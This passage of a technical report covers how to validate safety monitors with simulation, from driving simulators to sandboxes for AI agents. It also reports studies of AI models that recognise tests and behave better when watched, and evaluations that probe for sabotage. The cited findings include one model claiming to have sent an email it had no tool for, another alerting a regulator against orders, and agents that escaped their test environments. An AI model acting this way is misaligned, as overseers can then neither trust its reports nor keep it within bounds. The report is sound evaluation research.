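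A developer might measure ε on ordinary real runs, which are easier to collect than real hazards, but nothing in the mathematics supports assuming that hazards differ by no more. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 paper that ε is often unknown, and describe it as a parameter for making the monitor more cautious, as is common in control engineering. That is a sensible way to choose a safety margin, but it makes the resulting 80% a design target, not a measured property of the real machine.

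### Pairing real trials with simulated twins

Control variates avoid ε by measuring the difference directly. The developer stages n real trials, simulates each of them under the same conditions, and adds k simulated runs of other situations from the same source. The estimate is:

estimate = real average − β × (average of the twins − average of the extra runs)

Suppose the monitor misses 12 of 100 real hazards and 8 of their 100 simulated twins, including 7 hazards that it misses in both forms. In 10,000 further simulated hazards it misses 5%. Its higher miss rate on the twins suggests that the 100 situations happened to be harder than usual, so the real figure of 12% is probably too high. The factor β sets how much of the difference between the two simulated rates to subtract from the real rate. Its best value here is 0.82, and the estimate is 12% − 0.82 × (8% − 5%) = 9.5%.

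A constant error in the simulator does no harm, because it affects the twins and the extra runs equally and cancels out. What matters is the correlation ρ between real and simulated results. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, derive the variance of the estimate, which is the square of its standard error:

variance = (variance of one real result / n) × (1 − ρ² × k / (k + n))

With abundant simulation, k / (k + n) is close to 1, so the last factor is close to 1 − ρ². Dividing the number of real trials by this factor gives the number of unpaired trials that would be equally informative.

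| Correlation | 100 paired real trials are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 133 |
| 0.8 | 278 |
| 0.9 | 526 |

In the example, the correlation is 0.69, so the 100 trials give the precision of about 188, and the standard error falls from 3.2 to 2.4 percentage points.

Luo and colleagues tried the method on real driving, using a simulator that reconstructs scenes from recorded drives. They estimated the average closest distance to another vehicle from 138 paired real and simulated drives through junctions, plus 781 more simulated drives. The real and simulated distances had a correlation of 0.995, and adding simulation reduced the variance of the estimate by 83%. Without simulation, the same precision would have taken 807 real drives. The number of simulated drives limited the reduction, because even a perfect simulator would have left 15% of the variance with 781 additional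 drives.

A test on a four-legged robot gave the opposite result. The team measured how closely the robot followed speed commands in 200 pairs of real and simulated runs. The correlation between the real and simulated results was 0.07, so the simulator was almost useless for this purpose. Training a small network on 50 of the pairs to predict the real result from the simulated one and the command raised the correlation to 0.62. By the team's formula, 145 pairs would then give the precision of 200 real runs, but the 50 training pairs bring the total to 195, so the network helps mainly when its training data come from somewhere else.

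In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) used a closely related estimate with β fixed at 1. Their robot arm picked up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and they reconstructed each one in simulation from a photograph. With 60 pairs, the method saved over 25% of the real trials for one robot policy (correlation 0.72) and over 20% for another (0.59). When they left out a starting position that was difficult in both simulation and reality, the second policy's correlation fell to −0.05 and the savings disappeared.

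These savings are well below those expected from 1 − ρ², which are 52% for the first policy. One reason is that Badithela and colleagues calculate wider confidence intervals that are valid even for small samples. They warn that the usual intervals for control variates can be too narrow. In a test between two simulator settings, where they knew the true value approximately, the usual intervals contained that value less often as the number of simulated runs grew.

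Pairing simulated tests with real ones also takes care, because a tiny difference in where an object lies can decide whether a grasp succeeds. Badithela and colleagues therefore simulated each starting position 20 times with small shifts and averaged the results. They took their extra simulated objects from a separate online collection, filtered to resemble the real ones. If the objects in that collection are easier than the real ones, the estimate is biased, and the confidence interval does not account for that bias.

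### When exact twins are impossible

Many real trials have no exact simulated twin because nobody measured where everything was. In *X4Val*, Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026) replace the twin with a network trained to predict the real result from a description of the situation, such as the camera image at the start. The training data can come from simulation, older software or another country. The estimate is the average prediction over many real situations, plus the average prediction error in the real trials. A bad predictor makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

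In one test, the team evaluated a driving model in Germany that had been trained in the United States. Using results from American roads and about 87,000 German scenes where the model had not been evaluated reduced the variance by 15% to 20%. In another test, the team used 1,000 results from each of five earlier versions of a driving model to help evaluate the sixth. This reduced the variance by 38%, so 200 evaluations gave about the same precision as 325 would have without the earlier results. However, the second test used a more elaborate simulation in place of real driving.

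The second test matters for monitors because, as Terrosi and colleagues showed, a prevention rate measured before a network is retrained does not apply afterward. Old results can still train the predictor, but the correction has to come from trials of the new version in situations that represent its use.

### Why rare misses are harder

Most of these experiments estimated the average of a quantity that varies from run to run, such as a distance, or a success rate far from 0 and 100%. A good monitor rarely misses a hazard. If it misses 1% of them, 100 real trials contain one miss on average, which is too few to calculate a meaningful correlation. The 2025 paper on driving also states that its method covers averages and not the extremes that matter most for safety.

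A pessimistic simulator also limits the gain. If the monitor misses 10% of simulated hazards and 2% of real ones, the correlation between the simulated and real yes-or-no results cannot exceed 0.43, even if every real miss also occurs in simulation. Adding simulated tests then makes 100 real trials as informative as at most 122 real trials alone. Recording the distance left when the car stops gives more information per trial than a yes-or-no result, but a good estimate of the average distance does not establish how often it is zero.

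### Simulation as prior evidence

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible miss rate, and updates it with results from real tests. Simulated results can supply the prior. Each simulated hazard then counts as a fraction w of a real one, from w = 0 (ignored) to w = 1 (counted the same as a real hazard).

Suppose the monitor misses 30 of 3,000 simulated hazards (1%) and 3 of 60 real ones (5%). The table shows the result for four weights, assuming the analyst considers all miss rates equally likely before seeing any data.

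| Weight w | Simulated hazards count as | Average miss rate | 95% probability that the rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 real ones | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| 0.1 | 300 | 1.9% | 3.3% |
| 0.01 | 30 | 4.7% | 9% |
| 0 | 0 | 6.5% | 12% |

The same data support a limit of 1.4% or 12%, depending on the weight w, which came from neither test. When the simulated tests get full weight, the 60 real trials hardly affect the limit. Yet the real trials appear to conflict with the simulation, because three or more misses in 60 would occur only about 2% of the time if the real rate were 1%. An analyst should check for such a conflict before combining the data, and reduce the weight if there is one. Past comparisons between the same simulator and real trials are the best basis for choosing w, but few developers will have them for hazards.

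Reliability engineers have developed a more cautious approach, conservative Bayesian inference, for systems that fail too rarely to support a detailed prior. The assessor states only a partial belief, such as being 90% confident from simulation results that the real miss rate is at most 1%. Many priors fit this belief, and the calculation uses the one that gives the least favourable result.

Suppose the claim is that the real miss rate is at most 5%, and the monitor then catches all n real hazards. In the least favourable prior, the rate is exactly 1% with probability 0.9 and just above 5% with probability 0.1. The remaining confidence is:

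confidence = 0.9 × 0.99ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.99ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.95ⁿ)

After 20 real hazards without a miss, the confidence is 95%. Without the simulated evidence, a similar claim would take 59 hazards, so the prior belief replaces about 39 staged hazards. For the claim that the miss rate is at most 1%, the confidence stays at 90% however many hazards the monitor catches, because the rate might be just above 1% and the difference would be hard to detect in real trials.

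With this approach, a single miss reduces the confidence to zero, because the least favourable prior then puts the 90% on a miss rate of exactly zero, which the miss rules out. Assessors can prevent this by assuming from the start that the monitor is imperfect, but they must then defend that assumption too. The 90% is still a judgement about the simulator, and 30,000 more simulated hazards do not by themselves justify raising it.

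### How regulators accept a simulator

Vehicle regulators do not ask for ε, ρ or w. They ask the manufacturer to show that a simulator is credible for a stated use. The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles divides credibility into five properties:

- capability, meaning what the simulator can represent and the risks of relying on it
- accuracy, meaning how well it reproduces real data
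- correctness, meaning how sound its data and algorithms are
- usability, meaning the training and procedures its users need
- fitness for purpose, meaning how well it suits the vehicle and its operating domain

The United Nations rules of June 2026 take a similar approach. According to UN News (2026), manufacturers must ensure that their test environments, including virtual tools, meet strict credibility criteria, and must have an audited safety management system for the vehicle's whole life cycle. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) also lists validated virtual test environments among the requirements.

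The rules consist of two parallel texts. UN Regulation 185 is for countries where an authority approves each vehicle type before sale, and it covers passenger and goods vehicles of all sizes and light four-wheeled vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). A Global Technical Regulation also serves countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The law firm Sidley says in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the March draft of the second text puts considerable weight on the credibility of tests. Because the rules rely mainly on the safety case, a manufacturer has to convince an assessor that its simulator is accurate enough.

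To make such an argument for the braking monitor, the manufacturer could first state the intended use, for example emergency stops for stationary cars at up to 54 km/h on dry and wet roads. It would then set the largest acceptable error for each quantity that decides the outcome, such as half a metre in stopping distance and 0.1 seconds in alarm time. Drivers would carry out the stops on a test track, and engineers would simulate each one with the measured speed, road surface and obstacle position. The assessor could accept the simulator for this use if the errors stay within the limits, or for dry roads only if the errors exceed the limits on wet ones.

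The track tests have to differ from the ones the engineers used to tune the simulator, or the comparison will look better than it should. They should also cover the limits of the intended use, where small errors are most likely to change the outcome.

A successful track check establishes accuracy only for the conditions tested, usually dummy targets and good visibility. Applying the result to a fallen crate at night requires judgement. Lambertenghi and colleagues found that 94% of the 235 studies in their mapping study report some procedure for validating or measuring the reality gap, so the existence of a validation report is not very informative. They recommend judging each comparison against the claim it is meant to support.

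### Which real trials to buy first

Suppose the developer of the braking monitor has the budget to stage 100 hazards. Some of that money should go first to cheaper tests. Twenty full brake applications on dry and wet surfaces, with nothing in the way, measure the brakes' delay and force. Forty slow approaches to cars, dummies and crates, by day and night, measure how far away the sensors detect each of them. These runs endanger nobody, and they provide data for correcting the simulator's brake and sensor models, the two parts that matter most for an emergency stop. Correcting those models makes each later comparison between a staged hazard and its simulation more informative.

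The next step is ordinary driving with the monitor switched on but disconnected from the brakes. This measures how often the monitor raises false alarms, which staged hazards cannot do, however many are run.

The developer then stages 40 hazards, split about equally between stationary cars, pedestrians and cargo at night, and simulates each one. Engineers record whether the car hit the target and how much distance remained, because the distance can reveal a mismatch even when both the real and simulated cars stop in time. If the correlation over 40 pairs is 0.8, the true value is probably between 0.65 and 0.89, and the 40 trials are as informative as 69 to 192 unpaired ones. The correlation estimates within each class are even less precise, but good enough to plan the next 50 trials.

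Badithela and colleagues suggest choosing more real trials where simulation and reality differ most. For a fixed number of trials, the standard error is smallest if each class receives trials in proportion to

share of real hazards × √(miss rate × (1 − miss rate)) × √(1 − ρ²)

The table applies this to the made-up hazard mixes from the discussion of scenario coverage, with assumed correlations.

| Hazard | Miss rate | Correlation | Share, original network | Trials | Share, retrained network | Trials |
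|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary car | 2% | 0.8 | 90% | 38 | 50% | 10 |
| Pedestrian | 5% | 0.6 | 8% | 7 | 20% | 8 |
| Cargo at night | 40% | 0.3 | 2% | 5 | 30% | 32 |

For the original network, most of the money goes to stationary cars because they make up 90% of the hazards, even though the monitor rarely misses them. For the retrained network, nearly two-thirds goes to cargo at night, a hazard that is now common, often missed by the monitor and poorly simulated. The developer should therefore estimate the current network's mix of hazards before booking the track.

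The developer then uses the exposure formula to combine the class results into an estimate of the field miss rate. For the retrained network, the standard error is about 3.1 percentage points on a miss rate of 14%. Without simulation, 50 trials from the field mix would give a standard error of 4.9 points, and it would take about 128 such trials to match the precision of the planned ones. These figures assume that the miss rates and correlations in the table are right. With only 10 trials on stationary cars, a single miss would change the estimate considerably and warrant its own investigation.

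Someone outside the team should choose the hazards for the last ten trials, using ones that are not in the catalogue, such as a trailer without a car or a person lying on the road. Because nobody knows how often such hazards occur, the estimated miss rate should not include these results. A miss in these trials reveals a class of hazard that the simulations left out.

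## How test sandboxes for AI agents differ from real use

Developers also use runtime monitors on AI agents that act through software, such as coding agents. A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits programs. A monitor can check each command and block one that would delete a company's database. Developers test these agents and monitors in a sandbox, an isolated environment with simulated or restricted tools.

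*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examines a typical sandbox called τ-bench. The agent works in customer service for an airline or a shop. It receives the company's rules, along with tools for reading and changing the company's database. A second language model plays a customer who wants, for example, a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. When the conversation ends, a program checks whether the database is in the correct state.

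Some sandboxes contain no working software. In Petri, an open-source testing tool, a language model called the auditor plays the user and writes the output of every tool the agent calls. The auditor follows a short description of the situation it should create, and another model judges the transcript afterwards.

### The parts of the gap

The reality gap of a sandbox has much the same parts as that of a driving simulator.

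| Driving simulator | Agent sandbox | Example of an error in the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor readings | Tool responses | A search returns a tidy list where the real service would time out |
| Other road users | Simulated users | The customer gives every detail in the first message |
| Mix of scenarios | Mix of tasks | Half the tasks offer a chance to do serious harm |
| Physics | Files, databases and accounts that keep their state | A deleted record reappears two steps later |
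| On-board computer | Harness, the program that connects the model to its tools | The tools have different names from those in the product |

A sandbox can run an exact copy of a database program, while a driving simulator can only approximate a wet road. Sandboxes lose this advantage when a language model makes up the tool responses instead of the program producing them.

Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, measured how well seven language models do this. Each model received the current state of a simulated system, a tool call and the tool's program code, and had to predict the reply and any changes to the state. When a call changed nothing, the models almost always left the state alone. On 300 calls that did change something, five of the seven models gave exactly the right reply 64% to 82% of the time, but the right new state only 10% to 23% of the time. (The other two often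 put their replies in the wrong format.)

Exact matching makes these results look somewhat worse than they are, because some values, such as clock times, cannot be predicted from the code. The models also ran without extended reasoning. But they were given the current state, which an auditor in Petri has to remember from the conversation. An agent may therefore receive a believable confirmation of a deletion that never happened in the simulated system. A monitor that reads only the replies would not detect the discrepancy, while one that inspects the files would find no damage and raise no alarm.

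Developers can check simulated tools against real ones. *MCP-Persona* (2026) took 50 recorded interactions with a workplace application's tools, half successful and half failed, and reconstructed the state before each one. The simulated tools started from the same state, so any difference between their responses and the recorded ones came from the simulation.

Simulated users can make the agent's work too easy. Zhou and colleagues had 451 people play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 language models in the same role. The same agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers, which is up to 39% fewer failures. It scored higher with most general-purpose models than with people. These models volunteered more information, were more polite and rarely complained. The people were also playing a part, so real customers may behave differently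 from them too.

The automatic check also often disagrees with people's judgments. People considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the check had marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it had passed. The check can reject a valid alternative solution, and a customer may be happy with a wrong booking. A monitor's detection and false alarm rates would therefore depend heavily on whether the check or people's judgments define a failure.

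### When the agent recognises the test

Engineers can measure a driving simulator's braking error and correct for it, because brakes work the same way whether or not anyone is testing them. An AI agent, however, may recognise a test from its content and behave better because someone is watching, or worse because nothing in the sandbox has real consequences. *Xeno-Interpretability* cites experiments in which reasoning about being tested reduced a model's covert actions, and removing that reasoning increased them.

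Suppose an agent takes a forbidden action in 2% of the tasks it considers real and in 0.2% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of sandbox tasks, its rate in the sandbox is

0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 0.2% = 0.56%

A monitor would then face 56 hazards in 10,000 sandbox tasks, but 200 in 10,000 real tasks if the agent believes they are all real. If a new model had the same two hazard rates but recognised 95% of tests, its sandbox rate would be 0.29%. It would look about twice as safe as the old model but behave the same in real use. A correction measured on the old model would therefore be wrong for the new one, even in an identical sandbox.

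An agent that recognises a test may commit fewer deliberate violations but still make about as many honest mistakes, such as deleting the wrong folder. Mistakes then make up a larger share of the hazards in the sandbox than in real use, and the monitor's detection rate there is a poor measure of how well it catches deliberate violations.

Newer models are better at telling tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026, *EvalDetectBench*) showed 746 records of tests and real conversations to 12 models and asked several questions about where each record came from. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the three commercial families. For Anthropic's models, AUROC rose from 0.76 to 0.89.

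These figures also put a lower limit on ε, the total variation distance used in the worst-case bound. If two sets of records differ by ε, no classifier can have an AUROC above 1 − (1 − ε)²/2. An AUROC of 0.89 therefore implies that ε is at least 0.53, far too large for the bound to be useful. The records also differ in topic and style, so the agent's rate of harmful actions may differ by much less. But a sandbox that looks realistic to people does not justify assuming a small ε.

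### Unrealistic environments and unusual tasks

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) separates two causes of evaluation awareness. The environment may reveal the test, for example through a suspiciously convenient tool or an obviously invented file. The task may also reveal it, even in a perfect copy of the real environment, if few users would request such a task, such as asking an agent to retrain its own successor.

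When a clue in the environment makes the agent suspect a test, the sandbox result is distorted because real use lacks that clue. When the task itself makes the agent suspicious, the distortion is smaller if people also give the agent such tasks in real use, since it would suspect a test there too. In the example, if the agent mistook 80% of these real tasks for tests, its rate of forbidden actions on them would be 0.56%, the same as in the sandbox.

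That argument holds only if the same kind of task raises the same suspicion in the sandbox and in real use. Developers cannot check this for tasks that no agent yet performs in real use, and many of the most serious risks arise in such tasks. Suspicion could also fade once the tasks become routine.

### The UK case study

Souly and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute tested whether four models from 2025 would sabotage safety research while working as assistants inside an AI company. The models were Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. They built the sandbox on Petri and modelled its tools and instructions closely on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

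To compare the sandbox with real use, the team reconstructed Claude Code sessions by the institute's staff from logged requests, had a language model summarise the task in each session, and ran those tasks in the sandbox. Differences between the original and re-created sessions therefore came mainly from the environment. The sabotage scenarios, run in the same sandbox, differed from the original sessions in both environment and task.

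To measure awareness, the team used a language model to search the agents' answers and any available reasoning for mentions of a test, and people reviewed the passages it flagged. The team also questioned models directly, either about a single record or about which of two records was more likely to be a test.

For the re-created everyday tasks, most models did worse than guessing when they compared a real record with a sandbox record. The best, Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. The sandbox thus removed most of the clues these models could use. This comparison covered only Claude models. All the real sessions came from Sonnet 4.5, while each model judged sandbox records it had produced itself. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues found that the model that writes a record affects how test-like it looks, and that every judge rated Opus 4.5's records the most like real use. Opus 4.5's writing style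 may therefore have hidden some flaws in the sandbox.

The models could still tell the sabotage scenarios from real sessions, and often explained that the situation was unusually sensitive. Unprompted, Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1% with it. For Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5% and 36.3%.

These rates depend on how testers count. When an agent voices suspicion, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try again, so one test may have several branches. Counting only the last branch gives a lower rate because it leaves out branches the auditor abandoned after the agent became suspicious.

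The team found no confirmed sabotage. A language model that judged the records had flagged some cases, but all those that people reviewed were false alarms. Unlike a runtime monitor, this judge read finished records and could not intervene. The same runs could be used to check a runtime monitor for false alarms, but not to calculate its detection rate, because they contain no confirmed hazards. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 also refused many of the tasks. An agent that refuses a task has little opportunity to sabotage it, so the number of runs useful for finding sabotage is smaller than the total.

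### Making the sandbox harder to recognise

In September 2026, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, tested two improvements to Petri. One, critique refinement, spends more computation on each message or tool response that the auditor writes:

1. The auditor writes a draft.
2. A copy of the tested model criticises whatever looks artificial.
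3. The auditor revises the draft.
4. Another copy of the tested model compares the two versions and keeps the one that looks more like real use.

The main version starts with four drafts, revises each twice and chooses among the results in a knockout tournament.

The other improvement, DISH, runs the tested model inside the harness of a real product, such as Claude Code. The model receives the product's actual instructions and tool definitions, but the auditor still simulates the tool results.

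The team measured realism by showing the tested model a sandbox record and a real one, and asking which was more realistic. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the model chose the sandbox record. If the model could not tell the sandbox from real use, it would choose the sandbox record 50% of the time.

| Tested model | Standard Petri, general tests | With critique refinement | Standard Petri, coding tests | With a real harness |
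|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Critique refinement helped with every model, but Opus 4.8 still picked the real record in 93% of comparisons. The real harness made a statistically significant difference only for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, partly because there were just 24 coding tests. Using both methods gave the best result for every model on these tests, including 9% for GPT-5.5.

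The extra computation could instead be used for longer tests. Ahlqvist and colleagues gave the auditor 235 turns instead of 30 and let it try several branches. For Sonnet 4.6, the most realistic branch won 18% of comparisons, against 28% for critique refinement on the same set of tests. But the longer tests produced the most worrying behaviour, so they are still useful for finding failures in models that do not adapt to being tested.

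To separate the effect of the environment from that of the task, the team re-created 50 real coding sessions from their opening messages. Even the better of the two methods won less than 20% of comparisons for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. The UK case study, which used older models, came much closer to parity. Newer models may be better at spotting the same flaws, but the studies also differed in their harnesses, questions and real records.

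### Realism also changes the hazards

Critique refinement made the harmful purpose of the tests less obvious. In one standard test, the instructions told the agent it was a shopping assistant for an illegal drug market, and Sonnet 4.6 refused every request. In the refined version, the instructions looked like those of an ordinary online shop and the user wrote like an ordinary customer. The model searched for sellers, returned a ranked list, and stopped one turn later.

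Other models reacted differently to the refined tests. Opus 4.8 more often reported actions it had not taken, such as sending an email when it had no email tool. GPT-5.5's overall score for worrying behaviour fell, largely because the refined tests removed the pressure that had led it to take drastic steps, such as alerting a regulator against orders. The blunter versions produced few such false reports and contained many openly harmful requests, so the overall miss rate of a monitor tested only on them might not hold for the refined tests.

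Making a sandbox more realistic can also remove the hazard it is meant to test. A sandbox containing only routine programming would look very realistic but test nothing dangerous. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.5's tests scored 0.88 for keeping to their intended purpose before refinement and 0.73 afterwards. The score fell because the criticism from the copy of GPT-5.5 referred to the test's specific goal in about 9% of cases, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. The gains in realism remained when the team counted only tests that had kept to their purpose.

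### Awareness that a model does not voice

The simplest measure of awareness is how often a model mentions being tested, which is most useful when compared with the rate in real use. In traditional alignment tests, signs of awareness were roughly 100 to 1,000 times as common as in production traffic, according to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that a newer model, Beam, mentioned being tested about as often in tests as on real prompts, except in tests of jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules).

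Equal rates do not show that the model treats both situations alike, because it may recognise a test without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined six open models. A simple classifier using the models' internal activations separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness, and the correlation between the internal signal and the awareness expressed in the answers was below 0.19.

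The internal signal does not prove hidden awareness either, because the test prompts and real prompts came from different collections and the classifier may partly have reacted to topic or style. However, Heidari and colleagues found that strengthening the signal made models mention tests more often, so it has some influence on what the models write.

Ahlqvist and colleagues found that with 11 rounds of criticism per message, Opus 4.7's average score for voiced awareness fell from 19% of the scale to under 1%, but the model still preferred the real record in 89% of comparisons. A developer who counted only mentions would have concluded that the problem was solved. In the UK case study, the institute found no mention of a test by GPT-5, but it could not read the model's full reasoning, where mentions might have appeared.

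Asking the model directly whether it is being tested can overstate its awareness, because the question draws attention to clues that the model might otherwise ignore. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore treat the awareness a model voices unprompted as a lower limit, and its answers to direct questions as closer to an upper limit. The upper limit assumes that the model answers honestly.

### What a sandbox should record

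*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) proposes a single framework for testing robots, industrial controllers and software agents. It describes a sandbox in eight parts: the system under test, its environment, the boundary around them, the inputs that testers can vary, the measurements, the means of intervening, the stored evidence and the remaining risks. The evidence falls into six classes, which the table applies to a monitor for a coding agent.

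| Evidence | What to keep | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | Every task, user instruction and random seed | The tests left out an important hazard |
| Platform | Versions of the model, monitor, tools and harness | A new model, not a better monitor, caused the improvement |
| Execution | Every tool call, response, alarm and intervention, with times | The alarm came after the file was gone |
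| Ground truth | The actual state of files and databases | A tool reported a change that never happened |
| Disturbances | Injected faults and attacks | The attacks were too easy to detect |
| Governance | Approvals and the claim the test should support | Someone reused the result for another product |

Singh and colleagues then grade the evidence on 15 dimensions, such as reproducibility, containment and transfer to real use. Each grade is absent, weak, moderate or strong. A claim can be no stronger than the lowest grade among the dimensions it needs:

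strength of the claim ≤ lowest necessary grade

One of their examples is an agent that completes most of its tasks on copies of websites and with simulated tools. It has strong grades for complete records and repeatable tests. But it has no grade for containment, because nothing shows that permission limits would contain it if it had access to real accounts. The claim that it is safe with such access is therefore unsupported. The tests support only the claim that it completes tasks with the tools and permissions it had in the sandbox.

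The sandbox's isolation also needs checking. Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed in July 2026 that agents had left their test environments, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026).

The grades are judgements, and Singh and colleagues stress that the lowest one is not a probability of safety. None of the 15 dimensions specifically covers evaluation awareness, so it would have to count under transfer. The transfer grade for a monitor of AI agents should apply to one version of the agent at a time, because the next version may recognise more of the tests. Raising that grade requires comparing sandbox results with records of the same agent in real use, not running more sandbox tasks.

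## Predicting deployed behaviour and monitor errors from real usage

Sandbox tests start from invented situations, but developers can also start from records of real use. They can cut off a recorded conversation just before any reply and have a new model write that reply instead. A recorded drive is less flexible and has limited value for testing a new driver, because the recorded traffic does not react to what the new driver does.

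In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) used this method, which they call deployment simulation, to forecast how often a new model would misbehave. They then compared the forecasts with what happened after release, which is rarely done for sandbox tests.

### How the forecast works

1. The team draws random user messages from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes the rest.
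2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the team's list.
4. A grader, which is another language model with fixed instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, labels every reply. The share it labels as misbehaviour is the forecast.
5. After release, the same graders label real replies from the new model.

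The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four ChatGPT models (GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4) from August 2025 to March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the others concerned deception, such as inventing a tool's results. All were rare. The graders found the most common one, presenting made-up facts as true, in 0.3% of GPT-5.4's real replies.

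The team compared its forecasts with two simpler ones. The first was that the new model would misbehave as often as the previous one. The second was based on OpenAI's difficult-prompt tests, made up of real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave.

### What the forecasts got right and wrong

The table shows six of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Previous model, real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, real use |
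|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Help with violent crime | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Harassment | 56 | 37 | 63 |
| Made-up facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. The forecast of how often this would happen was 21 times too low, the largest error for GPT-5.4, and it predicted that the rate would fall when it actually tripled.

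Across three releases, the forecasts were good at predicting whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts got the direction right in 12 of the 13 cases that the difficult prompts also covered (92%), while the difficult prompts got it right in 7 (54%). Three of the difficult prompts' six errors concerned extremism, where neither the old nor the new model gave any unsafe answers, so the test predicted no change. Without extremism, the forecasts were right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7. With smaller changes included, the forecasts were right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

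The predicted rates were less impressive, with a median error of a factor of 1.5 in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but a high correlation is easy to reach when some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a correlation with real rates of about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for the previous model's rates.

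The team had registered its main comparisons and scoring rule in advance. The score measures how improbable the observed number of cases would be if the forecast were right. On this score, deployment simulation forecast 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour better than the previous model's rate did, but its average was slightly worse. Common kinds and large errors dominate the average, and a perfect forecast for calculator hacking alone would have given simulation the better average. Simulation did better for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for 3 of the 9 whose rate changed less. A developer does not know before release which rates will change that much.

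On average, the forecasts did better than the difficult prompts (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues do not count this as confirmation because they corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes. The forecasts they registered before GPT-5.4's release did not significantly beat either alternative. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts six weeks after release, before looking at the real rates. The published results therefore come from blind forecasts made too late to inform the release decision.

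### Finding misbehaviour that is not on the list

The audit found no new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4. The team assumed that the audit finds any behaviour that occurs at least ten times. A behaviour with a true rate of 0.003% would occur about 20 times in such a sample, with a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. Allowing for up to ten new kinds, the team could therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, any with a rate above 0.003%.

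The conclusion depends on the assumption about the audit, and there is little evidence for that assumption. Calculator hacking was the only new misbehaviour the team knew of in the period. The team later ran the audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1, where the behaviour first appeared, and the audit found it. But calculator hacking was relatively common in that model, so this result does not show how well the audit detects rarer behaviour.

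### Where the largest errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because users ask the new model for different things, or because the replay differs from the real product. Once GPT-5.4 had its own users, the team could separate the two by replaying GPT-5.4's conversations with GPT-5.4 itself:

forecast / real rate = (rate on old conversations / rate on new conversations) × (rate on new conversations / real rate)

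GPT-5.4 writes the replies in every term. The first ratio compares two replays, so it reflects only the change in conversations. The second compares a replay with real use of the same model, so it reflects only the effect of the replay environment. The two errors can cancel. If old conversations multiply the rate by 1.6 and the replay halves it, the forecast is 0.8 times the real rate and looks accurate.

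The replay environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software, since fixed, that generated replies differently from the real product. Changes in what users ask still matter. Misbehaviour rates often varied more while one model was in use than from one model to the next, so the team suggests replaying only the most recent conversations. OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during those periods, which may explain part of the variation.

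Developers can measure the environment error before a release by using the current model to replay its own conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that such a check on GPT-5.5 gave a median error of a factor of 1.2. For the GPT-5.6 forecast, OpenAI compared simulations of the new and old models so that errors common to both would cancel.

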